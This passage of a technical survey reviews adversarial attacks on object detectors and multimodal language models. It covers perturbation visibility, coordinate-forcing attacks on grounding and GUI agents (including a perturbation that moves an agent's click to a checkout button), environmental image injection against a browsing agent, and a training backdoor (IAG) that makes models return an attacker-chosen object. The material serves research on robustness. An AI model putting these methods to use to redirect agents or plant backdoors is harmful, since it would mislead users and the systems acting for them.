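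Stopping early avoids unnecessary change, but the attack follows a single path and does not search for the least visible perturbation. It is also untargeted, since raising the total loss does not specify a label or a box.

Pham and colleagues define distortion as 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation between the original and perturbed images, which measures how closely their pixel values vary together. On several sizes of YOLOv8, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of cases at a distortion of 10%, and allowing more distortion raised the success rate only slowly. The detectors in this test reported only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75. A lower threshold makes the attack harder because the attack has to reduce each object's confidence further.

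A distortion of 10%, meaning a correlation of 0.9, is not a small change. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the image, the correlation between the original and perturbed images is $1/\sqrt{1+q^2}$, where $q$ is the standard deviation of the perturbation divided by that of the image. A correlation of 0.9 gives a $q$ of about 0.48, so if a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, the perturbation has a standard deviation of about 29. The measure also misses some obvious changes. For example, darkening every pixel by the same amount leaves the correlation at 1, so the distortion is zero.

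For a picture of a bear, the correlation ranged from 0.9996 for the smallest YOLOv8 model to 0.9436 for the largest. By the same calculation, the perturbations would have standard deviations of about 2 and 21 levels. Pham and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible but acknowledge that the changes become more visible on larger models.

In two examples, the attack took much longer to hide overlapping objects than separate ones. It removed all detections of separate objects after 90 iterations, but needed about 580 when an orange's box lay inside a person's box. Two images are too few to establish how much overlap matters, but the difference is consistent with the difficulty of satisfying several conditions with the same pixels.

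Perturbations computed on YOLOv8x, the largest model, transferred best. They lowered the mAP of the smaller YOLOv8s from 33.3% to 2.9%, while perturbations computed on the smallest model lowered YOLOv8x's mAP only from 40.0% to 29.5%. Part of this difference may arise because the attack changes images more when it is run on larger models. Pham and colleagues report the relative fall in mAP as a "success rate", so their 91% for YOLOv8s means that its mAP fell by 91%, not that 91% of attempts succeeded.

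### Every object adds a condition

An attack plan for a whole image requires several things at once. Each object needs the right label, enough confidence and a box close enough to its target, and no unwanted box may remain. If $c_j$ is positive whenever condition $j$ fails, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad c_j(x+\delta) \le 0 \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, m$$

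Let $\epsilon_j$ be the smallest budget that satisfies condition $j$ alone. A perturbation that satisfies all the conditions must satisfy each one, so its budget is at least the largest $\epsilon_j$. If three objects need 2, 3 and 11 levels separately, attacking all three needs at least 11, and possibly more, because a change that helps with one object can undo progress on another.

The $L_2$ norm of the perturbation also grows with the number of objects attacked, even if the changes to them do not interfere with each other. Two changes with norms of 3 and 4 in separate parts of an image have a combined norm of 5. An attacker who has to keep the total change small therefore benefits from altering fewer objects, as in Pick-Object-Attack.

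A fixed sum of losses handles these conditions poorly because the total can fall when the easy objects improve, even if the hardest one gets worse. Raising the weight of the whole attack loss may eventually satisfy the hardest condition, but it also pushes the easy objects further than necessary. *Fast Local Attack* (2020) formulates its attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that removes every original detection. It attacks the whole image at once, which it found more efficient than attacking the objects individually.

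*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) gives each condition its own adaptive weight, because a search for a single weight cannot balance the many conditions involved in attacking a segmentation network. Each pixel's label is a condition, so a 2,048 × 1,024 image from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has about 2.1 million.

The attack is based on the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty $P(c_j, \rho_j, \mu_j)$ for each condition. The multiplier $\mu_j$ is the condition's current weight, and $\rho_j$ controls how sharply the penalty grows. In the general method, as *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes it, the new weight is the slope of the penalty at the current value of $c_j$. For the penalty that Rony and colleagues use, this slope is

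$$\mu_j^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \mu_j + 2\mu_j\rho_j c_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_j^2 c_j^2 & \text{if } c_j \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu_j}{\left(1-\max(1,\rho_j)\,c_j\right)^2} & \text{if } c_j < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\mu_j$ and $\rho_j$ are both 1. The condition's weight rises to 2.125 if the image misses it by 0.5, and falls to 0.44 if the image satisfies it with 0.5 to spare. This shifts weight toward the conditions the image does not yet satisfy. DAG's active set does this more crudely, giving a weight of 1 to candidates that still have their true label and 0 to the rest.

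After each gradient step, a second step trims the largest pixel changes, which reduces the $L_\infty$ norm directly. The attack also gradually drops the hardest 1% of conditions, because Rony and colleagues count an image as a success when 99% of its pixels meet their conditions. If it kept them, the weights on a few nearly impossible conditions would keep rising and make the whole perturbation larger.

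The new attack needed far smaller changes than DAG. To impose a plausible street layout on Cityscapes images, it needed a median $L_\infty$ change of 1.15 levels on one network, compared with 11.34 for DAG. On PASCAL VOC, where the target was "background" everywhere, the medians were 0.25 and 4.21. When an attack needs a large change, the cause may therefore be a poor search. The smallest of these changes would be lost in an ordinary 8-bit image, because rounding to whole levels erases any change below half a level. Rony and colleagues note that their attack does not produce images in that format.

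No published attack on object detectors appears to use this method. One obstacle is that each weight must stay with the same condition across iterations. Faster R-CNN's proposals shift as the image changes, so an attacker would need to track them, much as LGP does. YOLO detectors would be easier because each candidate belongs to a fixed grid cell and anchor. The conditions would also need a common scale, since a difference between class scores and a shortfall in IoU have different units.

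Dropping the hardest 1% would not work for a detector. The attack could ignore 106 of YOLOv3's 10,647 candidates, which is easily enough for every object to keep its original label. Counting objects instead of candidates would leave nothing to drop in an image with seven objects, because 99% success would require success on all seven.

### How to measure visibility

The $L_\infty$ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so it can be the same whether one pixel changes or all of them do. The $L_2$ norm doesn't depend on where the changes are. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, and equals 1 when the images are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is the distance between a trained network's features for the two images, and equals 0 when they are identical.

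Studies with human observers have found that pixel norms are poor measures of visibility, but their findings on the alternatives differ. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no pixel norm matched human perception, and neither did SSIM or distances between network features. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also rejected pixel norms but described image-quality measures as a solid replacement. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how visible different kinds of attack were to people. That correlation is across types of attack, so LPIPS may be less reliable for a single image.

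*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting both LPIPS and $L_2$ for attacks on detectors, because papers apply their perturbation limits too differently for a fair comparison.

Even an LPIPS score is hard to interpret without a reference point. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 and a mean SSIM of 0.892 for attacks with a budget of 8 levels. Saving an image as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, while cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The perturbation therefore scores about the same as a crop that few people would notice, but the two may not be equally visible, because a crop shifts the picture slightly and a perturbation adds a pattern. The paper does not claim that its perturbations are invisible,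 because some of the altered images looked different on close inspection.

### What people noticed

In the largest of these human tests, Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. The participants identified over 80% of the altered images at a budget of 8 levels and most at 4, but missed nearly all the images with the smallest changes. They had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for, which probably made the task easier.

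*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower detection rates with a different attack, although its participants were also looking for perturbations. They identified 27.4% of the altered images with a budget of 8 levels and 42% with a budget of 16. In a second test, participants saw 40 altered images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% from each of two others. Because every image was altered, these percentages are not detection rates and only compare the attacks with each other. They show that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility.

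*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) tested images for locating people's joints, a task closer to detection. Thirty-six people compared original and altered images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (not visible) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for perturbation budgets up to 8 levels and above 2.5 for budgets of 16 and 32.

| Budget | Share of the full range | Largest difference it can create between two equal neighbouring values | Attacks with this budget |
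|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1% | 16 levels | TOG |
| 16 | 6.3% | 32 levels | TFA |
| 30 | 11.8% | 60 levels | Helper objects, GLOW |

A perturbation of 8 levels can look like faint grain on a clear sky or plain wall and disappear in grass or foliage. At 16 levels the grain is usually easier to see, and at 30 it can be obvious even in moderately detailed areas. The pose-estimation test suggests that most people would see a change of 30 levels and find it annoying if they could compare it with the original. Without the original, they might mistake it for the effect of a poor camera or heavy compression.

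*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on a robust network. Attacks on detectors face a similar trade-off, since TFA rarely succeeded on Faster R-CNN with a perturbation budget of 8 levels or fewer.

None of these human tests used perturbations computed to fool an object detector. Li and colleagues assume that people would not notice the changes because the FID is low, and Pham and colleagues assume the same from their correlation measure and example pictures. Winter and colleagues also describe the attack with helper objects as invisible to the human eye, although its main results use a budget of 30 levels.

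## Forcing box coordinates from models that write them as text

The detectors discussed so far compute a box's coordinates as numbers. Multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input, can write them as text instead. In a task called visual grounding, a user describes an object, such as "the dog on the left", and the model outputs its box, such as "(312, 450), (508, 790)". Here the two pairs are opposite corners of the box, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An attacker who wants a different box has to make the model write different digits.

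### From candidate boxes to a string of digits

A grounding model has no candidate boxes, objectness scores or NMS. It writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. Each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. The attacker's target is therefore a short string $b^*$, and its log probability is a sum over its tokens:

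$$\log P(b^* \mid x', q) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P\left(b^*_j \mid b^*_{<j},\, x',\, q\right)$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $q$ is the question, $L$ is the number of tokens and $b^*_{<j}$ denotes the target tokens before token $j$. The attacker can increase this sum with the same signed gradient steps that TOG uses. No spare candidate can replace a box that the attack has changed, and the question supplies the label, which leaves only the box's position and size to control. However, the attacker has to anticipate the question or find a perturbation that works for many questions.

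*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) argues that imperceptible perturbations can precisely control each output token, and presents an attack that computes these perturbations. If that is right, they should also be able to control box coordinates, since a grounding model writes coordinates as tokens.

Coordinates pose a particular difficulty because the token loss ignores numerical distance. Ran and Zhao (2026) point out in *MissClick* that changing a hundreds digit by one moves a coordinate by 100 units, while the same change to a ones digit moves it by 1. Suppose the target is 500, and the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 in two places and 0.05 in the third. The loss is −2 ln 0.9 − ln 0.05 ≈ 3.21, whichever place has the low probability. An error in the last digit might produce 501, which is almost perfect, while an error in the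 first might produce 900, which is off by 40% of the image's width. TOG's location term would be much larger for 900 than for 501, because it grows with the square of the distance.

Giving the hundreds digit more weight solves only part of the problem. If the target is 500, a model about to write 499 has the wrong first digit, so its loss on that digit can be as high as if it were about to write 900.

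### One box for every question, or swapped boxes

*Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of attack on MiniGPT-v2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The images came from RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, three datasets of photographs with descriptions of individual objects. Each attack had a budget of 16 levels and took 100 steps of 1 level. A box counted as a match if its IoU with the reference box was above 0.5.

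The untargeted attack has two versions. One makes the model less likely to write the true box's coordinates. The other pushes the image features, which the model computes before writing any text, as far as possible from their original values.

The exclusive attack tries to make the model return the same box whatever the question. In the experiments, this box was in the top left corner and covered 4% of the image. The permuted attack gives each object the next object's box. In a picture of a dog, a cat and a chair, the dog gets the cat's box, the cat gets the chair's and the chair gets the dog's. Both targeted attacks maximise the log probability above and differ only in the target string.

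The table gives the share of answers that matched the reference box, averaged over the eight test sets.

| Attack | Reference box | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, image features | True box | 81.2% | 23.2% |
| Untargeted, box text | True box | 81.2% | 38.9% |
| Exclusive | Chosen corner box | 0.1% | 61.8% |
| Permuted | Another object's box | 8.9% | 30.1% |

For the untargeted attacks, a lower figure means a stronger attack. Gao and colleagues give the second average as 33.9%, but their eight separate results average 38.9%.

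The exclusive attack is direct evidence that a perturbation can force a box at chosen coordinates. The 0.1% match on original images shows that the corner usually has nothing to do with the question, so the attack does not depend on a suitable object being there. None of the attacks on ordinary detectors described above were tested for this kind of control. But the exclusive attack was tested with only one corner and one box size, so the results do not show whether an attacker could place a box anywhere.

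The permuted attack succeeded half as often, and its gain over the original images was only 21 percentage points. Gao and colleagues suggest that the corner box is easier because it is larger and always in the same place. Size could matter, because the IoU test allows larger errors for larger boxes. By the formula for sideways shifts, a box 200 units wide can be off by 67 units, but one 60 units wide by only 20. Using the same target for every image should not help by itself if the attack computes each perturbation separately. The digits for a corner may simply be easy to force. Moving a box of fixed size around the image would separate these explanations.

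The success rates and the published loss are also calculated one question at a time, so the rates do not show how often all the boxes in an image were swapped. If each swap had an independent 30% chance of success, three swaps would all succeed in fewer than 3% of images.

### A backdoor that returns the attacker's object

An attacker who can tamper with training can redirect answers more often. *IAG* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2025) plants a backdoor that makes a model return the box of an object the attacker chose, whatever the user asks for. Unlike the backdoor that shrinks cars' boxes in ordinary detectors, this one lets the attacker choose a different object each time, because a faint trigger in the image determines the object.

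The table shows how often the answer had an IoU above 0.5 with the chosen object's box. The first three columns are for the validation sets.

| Model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 65.9% | 68.1% | 50.2% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.9% | 54.7% | 41.3% | 40.2% |
| Ferret-7B | 48.9% | 40.7% | 35.3% | 29.0% |

The backdoor usually lowered the models' accuracy on clean images by 1 to 3 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not detect it. Three existing defences had almost no effect on the attack's success rate on InternVL.

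Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the wide variety of possible targets and to small errors in the generated coordinates, which can bring the IoU below 0.5. The models' ordinary mistakes also contribute. On clean COCO images, the backdoored InternVL located the right object only 69.9% of the time, so it could hardly have found the attacker's object much more often. The attack's success rate was about two thirds of the clean accuracy on COCO, three quarters on RefCOCO and three fifths on RefCOCOg. On RefCOCOg, most of the shortfall remains even after allowing for ordinary mistakes.

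The backdoor sends the answer to another object, which is close to the goal of the permuted attack. That attack succeeded 30% of the time without access to training. The two experiments used different models, so the gap in success rates only roughly measures what tampering with training adds. The backdoor also redirects answers to objects in the image, whereas the exclusive attack can use an arbitrary corner.

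### When the coordinates decide a click

Coordinates matter most when software acts on them. A screen-reading agent takes a screenshot and an instruction, such as "change the quantity", then writes the coordinates of the matching button or field and clicks there. In one of Ran and Zhao's examples, a perturbation moved the click from a quantity field to the checkout button.

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could move the click to the top left corner of the screen. The target covered 0.04% of the screen, or 20 × 20 units on the scale from 0 to 1,000. The attack raised the probability of the target text, using the same budget and number of steps as Gao and colleagues. At high resolution, it succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on OS-Atlas, which writes a box and clicks its centre, and 9.9% on UGround, which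 writes a single point. At low resolution, it succeeded in 3.7% and 23.3% of attempts on these two models, and in 76.3% on SeeClick, an older model.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that boxes may be harder to force than points. A box has four coordinates instead of two, so the model has twice as many chances to write a wrong digit. But OS-Atlas and UGround were also trained differently, so a fair test would train one model to write both formats.

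These low rates depended heavily on the loss. Ran and Zhao compared four losses for attacking the same two models, again with a budget of 16 levels and 100 steps. They chose targets at random from the other elements on the same screen. They included only tasks that the model solved on the original screenshot, and no target overlapped the correct element, so chance hardly contributed to the results.

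One of the losses measures distance. It replaces each digit with its expected value, which makes the coordinate a smooth function of the pixels:

$$\tilde{c} = \sum_j a_j \sum_{v=0}^{9} v\, p_j(v)$$

Here $p_j(v)$ is the probability of digit $v$ in place $j$, and $a_j$ is 100, 10 or 1 for a three-digit number. The attack then increases or decreases the squared distance between the expected click and a reference point. Another loss raises the probability of each target digit $d_j$ and weights it by its place:

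$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_j a_j \log p_j(d_j)}{\sum_j a_j}$$

For a complete answer, the sums cover the digits of all the coordinates. The table gives the success rates. To succeed, a targeted attack had to move the click into the chosen element, while an untargeted one only had to move it out of the correct element.

| Loss | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, targeted | OS-Atlas, untargeted | UGround, untargeted |
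|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the answer | 13.1% | 15.6% | 37.9% | 27.1% |
| Digits only, equal weights | 35.2% | 50.7% | 43.9% | 27.0% |
| Digits weighted by place | 44.9% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 53.9% |
| Distance of the expected click | 15.7% | 27.6% | 75.1% | 72.9% |

The distance loss worked best for untargeted attacks but poorly for targeted ones, because a model writes the most probable digit rather than the expected one. Ran and Zhao give the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.48 to the digit 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The expected value is exactly 5, so a target of 5 seems to have been reached, but the model writes 1. An untargeted attack tolerates such errors because most wrong digits will do.

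Most of the improvement in targeted attacks came from computing the loss only on the digits, which added 22 percentage points on OS-Atlas and 35 on UGround. Weighting the digits by place value added another 10 and 12. The first gain is surprisingly large, because a model already predicts brackets and commas well, so they should have little effect on the gradient. The digit losses also compare each digit only with the other nine, rather than with the model's whole vocabulary as the standard loss does. The experiment does not separate the effect of this change from the effect of leaving out the other tokens.

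Even the best loss optimizes for one string, although any click inside the target would succeed. The median target covered 0.8% of the screen, equivalent to a square about 90 units wide, so thousands of clicks would have succeeded. A loss that rewarded their total probability would fit the attacker's goal better.

### Why nearly perfect optimisation can still fail

The attack computes its loss with the earlier target digits already in the answer, but when the model answers on its own, each digit depends on the ones it has written. On OS-Atlas, the correct hundreds digit was the most probable in 96% of cases during optimisation, but the model wrote it in only 58%. On UGround, the figures were 90% and 77%.

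This gap explains some puzzling failures. In failed attacks on OS-Atlas, the actual click had a median distance of 0.494 from the target on a normalised scale, roughly half a screen, even though the median for the expected click was only 0.019. A wrong token early in the answer probably leads the model back to the true position, because all the later digits depend on it. An attacker could try computing the loss on the digits the model actually writes, which would bring the optimisation closer to the final test.

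Attacks succeeded less often when the target was far from the correct element, even though changing one digit of a coordinate written as text can move a click across the screen. For the farthest quarter of targets, the success rate was 32% on OS-Atlas and 52% on UGround, compared with 45% and 63% overall. Target size had no consistent effect.

For OS-Atlas, an attack succeeds if the centre of the box falls inside the target, even if the box is the wrong size. The 45% success rate therefore measures control over the box's position, not its size. Gao and colleagues' IoU test is stricter about size.

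Smaller budgets still gave the attacker considerable control. On a sample of 300 tasks, the targeted attack with place weights had the following success rates:

| Budget (levels out of 255) | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| 8 | 40.2% | 55.8% |
| 16 | 46.5% | 66.1% |

Ran and Zhao show the altered screenshots but do not test whether people notice the changes. Many screens have large plain areas, where such changes are easiest to see.

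The perturbations were also fragile. Saving the altered screenshots as JPEGs at quality 75 reduced the targeted success rate to 4.6% on OS-Atlas and 3.8% on UGround, and a slight blur reduced it to 3.1% and 2.3%. The attack was not designed to withstand either change, and a version that was might survive better. JPEG compression also lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots by 5 percentage points, a significant drawback to using it as a defence for that model.

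An attacker rarely controls a whole screenshot, but may be able to upload one image to a website. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) tested this with an agent built on the open model UI-TARS-7B-DPO. The agent browsed an isolated copy of a music website, where a perturbation in one recommended image redirected it from its task. This case study shows that the attack can work while the page changes in response to the agent's clicks, but does not measure how often it succeeds.

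### Transfer to closed models

The attacks that force coordinates need gradients, which companies do not provide for closed models, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer from an open model. Gao and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Ran and Zhao all tested only open models.

Ran and Zhao's targeted perturbations transferred poorly between open models, succeeding in 3.4% of attempts from OS-Atlas to UGround and 8.7% in the other direction. Untargeted perturbations transferred better, at 17% and 39% respectively. Both models build on versions of Qwen2-VL, so they probably have more in common with each other than with a closed model from another company.

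Visible changes have had more success. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added ordinary icons to screenshots to draw clicks away from the correct element. A language model proposed what to add and where, and after each round a search kept the most distracting icons. The icons were not allowed to cover the correct element or look too much like it. The 19 models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model released by Anthropic in February 2026.

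| Model | Click missed the correct element | Click landed on an added icon |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B (open) | 51–52% | 23–28% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (open) | 33–34% | 23–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 22% | 15–16% |

The ranges cover two sets of icons, each optimised against a different open model. Both sets worked about equally well on Claude, so the decoys do not seem to exploit the quirks of one network, as pixel perturbations often do. Icons placed at random made Claude miss only about 3% of the time.

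In these rates, a screenshot counts as a success if any of up to 15 attempts worked, and each round kept the icons added in earlier rounds. After the first round of three attempts, Claude missed the correct element in only 7% to 8% of cases. An attacker with a single chance should therefore expect a rate well below 22%.

A click on an added icon is a kind of targeted success, since the attacker chose where to put the icon. Yang and colleagues control the click's position by placing the icon there, much as Eykholt and colleagues did with their stop sign stickers. The icon attack shows that a visible decoy can sometimes steer a closed model's coordinates, but it doesn't show that a faint perturbation could do the same.

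## How targeted attacks compare with untargeted ones

An attacker who accepts any error has more ways to succeed than one who needs a particular output. Few experiments test both goals under the same conditions, so it is less clear how much easier this makes the attack.

### The ordering and its limits

Let $U$ be the set of altered images on which the detector makes at least one error, and let $T$ be the set on which it returns the output the attacker chose. If the chosen output is wrong, every image in $T$ is also in $U$. Adding more images to a set can only lower its minimum or leave it unchanged, so

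$$\epsilon_U = \min_{x' \in U} \|x'-x\| \;\le\; \min_{x' \in T} \|x'-x\| = \epsilon_T$$

Each wrong output has its own set $T$, and $U$ is the union of these sets. The smallest untargeted change is therefore the same size as the smallest change for the easiest target. Suppose it takes a change of 3 levels to make the detector miss a stop sign, 6 to make it label the sign a kite and 9 to make it label the sign an umbrella, and no other error takes less than 3. An untargeted attack then needs 3 levels, and an attack with "umbrella" as its target needs three times as many.

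The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap, but Pick-Object-Attack provides a rough estimate for one detector. Its changes to the image were 2.4 to 2.8 times as large when it needed a chosen label. The gap also depends on the detector's output for the original image. If that output already contains an error, $\epsilon_U$ is zero, so a useful comparison has to treat the original output as correct or leave such images out.

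The ordering holds only if both attacks use the same thresholds and the same measure of size, and if "untargeted" means causing any error. Many attacks called untargeted are designed to ruin every detection at once. That can be harder than relabelling one object, and the proof does not cover it.

The proof also concerns the smallest changes that exist, and a search may not find them. An attacker who will accept any error can run several targeted attacks and keep the smallest change that works. If an untargeted attack does worse than a targeted one on the same images, either its search was poor or the two attacks had different definitions of success.

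### Disturbing one object by changing another

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* tests vanishing, mislabelling and untargeted attacks in one experiment. The attacker changes one object to disrupt the detection of another, for example by putting a sticker on a bench so that a car fails to detect a stop sign. This makes the attacker's intent hard to prove.

For each COCO image, the researchers randomly chose two non-overlapping objects that the detector had found correctly. They then ran three TOG attacks, each changing only the pixels inside the first object's box. The vanishing attack removed the second object from the target list, the mislabelling attack gave it a random wrong label, and the untargeted attack raised the detector's total training loss. They tested each combination of detector, attack and number of steps on 4,000 images. The attacks could set pixels to any valid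 value, but limiting each change to 0.05 (about 13 levels) lowered the success rates only slightly.

The paper plots its success rates but doesn't list the numbers, so the table gives estimates based on its regression coefficients and their standard errors. On YOLOv3, for example, the coefficient for mislabelling relative to vanishing is −0.943, which multiplies the odds of success by 0.39 and so lowers a rate of 33% to 16%. All rates are for 200 steps.

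| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| SSD | 32% | 21% | 22% |
| RetinaNet | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 7% | 3% | 6% |

On YOLOv3, both targeted attacks succeeded more often than the untargeted one. This does not contradict the ordering, because the untargeted attack tried to disturb every object, but the test counted only errors on the second object. In one image, changing a person made Faster R-CNN miss a kite and report bananas. If it had reported the bananas but still detected the kite, the output would have been wrong, but the test would not have counted the attack as a success.

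All three attacks counted as successful if the detector no longer correctly detected the second object with an IoU and a confidence of at least 0.3, so their success rates can be compared as measures of disruption. The rates do not show how often the attacker got the chosen result. A mislabelling attack could succeed without producing the chosen label, as in one of the paper's examples, where an attack on Cascade R-CNN makes a person disappear from the detections. The mislabelling rates are therefore upper limits on how often the chosen label appeared.

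The researchers expected mislabelling to work better when the detector already gave the chosen class a higher probability, but this probability had no consistent effect after they accounted for the object's confidence. The criterion may also explain this result. In the GLOW experiments, which required the chosen label to appear, labels close in meaning were easier to impose.

Vanishing attacks outperformed mislabelling attacks on all five detectors. The comparison is most direct on SSD and RetinaNet, where both attacks used only the class loss. The researchers had predicted this result because the background class covers everything COCO does not label, which should make it easier to reach than one particular class.

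### What made success more likely

Attacks succeeded more often when the detector was less confident about the second object and when the two objects were closer together. Changing a larger object also helped, except for mislabelling on Faster R-CNN. The next test used only images in which the detector's confidence in the second object was below 0.5, the changed object covered more than 25% of the image, and the gap between the two was less than 25% of the image's width or height. On these images, vanishing and mislabelling attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. Untargeted attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on the other three detectors.

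For most detectors and attacks, changing a square region next to the second object worked even better than changing a real object of the same size at the same distance. An attacker who alters a real object to hide the purpose of the change therefore usually succeeds less often.

The researchers recommend two-stage detectors as a defence, but RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, resisted the attacks about as well. They attribute its resistance to its training loss, which gives less weight to easy background examples. Another possible reason is that all three resistant detectors used the same image network, ResNet-50, with the same type of feature pyramid, while YOLOv3 and SSD used other networks. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

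The number of steps also affected the comparison. By the regression estimates, going from 10 to 200 steps multiplied the odds of success by about 5 to 10 for mislabelling, 3 to 5 for vanishing and 2 to 3 for untargeted attacks. A test limited to ten steps therefore makes mislabelling look weaker relative to the other attacks than a longer test would. Steps also got smaller as their number grew, so the gain may come partly from finer adjustments.

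### What the survey measured

Nguyen and colleagues tested several attacks on the same 5,000 COCO images, running each for up to ten steps. Most, including all those below, had a budget of 10 levels. The table gives the mAP in per cent after one and ten steps. CAT is the survey's name for the attack with helper objects, and EBAD is another relabelling attack, built for black-box use. CAT computed its perturbations on both detectors in the table, while EBAD used only the detector under attack.

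| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 1 step | Faster R-CNN, 10 steps | YOLOv3, 1 step | YOLOv3, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| TOG, untargeted | 48.3 | 25.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 |
| TOG, vanishing | 44.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| TOG, fabrication | 51.4 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 38.3 |
| CAT | 54.4 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| EBAD | 44.0 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 41.2 |

After one step, TOG's vanishing attack did more damage than its untargeted attack on both detectors, but after ten steps the untargeted attack did much more. EBAD did slightly less damage after ten steps than after one. Nguyen and colleagues link this drop to its perturbations shrinking from 10 levels to about 5 on average.

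The survey did not test TOG's mislabelling attack, and it did not check whether CAT or EBAD produced their target labels. Their modest effects on mAP, which CAT lowered by about 16% to 17%, are not evidence that they failed, because a targeted attack can succeed completely without reducing accuracy much. For example, if a detector correctly labels all seven objects in an image and an attack changes only one label as planned, accuracy falls by about 14%.

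The results also depend on the attack's implementation. In the original TOG experiments, vanishing reduced YOLOv3's mAP on COCO to 0.51%. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for different software and got 32.1% with a larger budget and the same number of steps. They warn that their results may differ from the original ones. They also report that fabrication lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 14.77%, but a fall from 58.1% to 45.0% is a 22.5% reduction. They mistakenly used YOLOv3's clean mAP in the calculation.

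### Newer detectors in the survey

Nguyen and colleagues also used EBAD to test how well perturbations transfer to newer detectors. They computed the perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 and used random noise of the same maximum size as a control. DETR lost 16.6% of its mAP under the attack and 5.5% under the noise. The larger version of Grounding DINO, a detector trained on both images and text, lost 4.1% under the attack and 2.5% under the noise. Noise of any kind could therefore cause much of the small effect on Grounding DINO.

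Using four surrogate detectors instead of two raised the accuracy losses to 25.5% for DETR and 6.1% for Grounding DINO. Accuracy fell most on small objects. With two surrogates, the larger Grounding DINO lost 11.9% of its accuracy on small objects but only 1.5% on large ones.

Detectors that resisted transferred attacks did not necessarily resist direct ones. In a test on 500 images, a small version of YOLOv3 lost 43.4% of its mAP when EBAD had access to it, but only 4.4% on average when the perturbation came from another detector. DETR lost about 8% in both cases, which made it look unusually robust, but later attacks on its internal mechanism were much more effective.

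### Disabling a detector through its attention

DETR's encoder updates the features at each image position by combining information from all the others. Attention weights determine how much each position contributes. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, changed these weights at positions inside the detected boxes. Their attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n|\mathcal{O}|S} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \left( Z^{(m)}_{ts}(x+\delta) - Z^{*(m)}_{ts} \right)^2$$

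Here $Z^{(m)}_{ts}$ is the score that softmax converts into the weight position $t$ gives to position $s$. $Z^*$ contains the scores the attacker wants, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of positions inside detected boxes, $S$ is the number of positions in the image, and $n$ is the number of parallel sets of attention weights.

One version of the attack sets all the desired attention scores to zero, so every position contributes equally and the encoder's attention gives every object the same average of the whole image. With a budget of 8 levels and ten steps, this reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1% to 0.97%. Three other versions, which reversed the scores, shuffled them or moved the peak to the least relevant position, reduced it to between 1.3% and 2.6%. Random noise with the same budget only reduced it to 39.9%.

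The attacker targets a pattern inside the network instead of choosing a label or box, and the loss does not use the detector's output. Unlike the features that TFA copies from a guide image, this pattern does not describe any object the detector should report.

AFOG's general version, which also has no target label or box, reduced the same DETR model's mAP to 4.1% with the same budget and number of steps.

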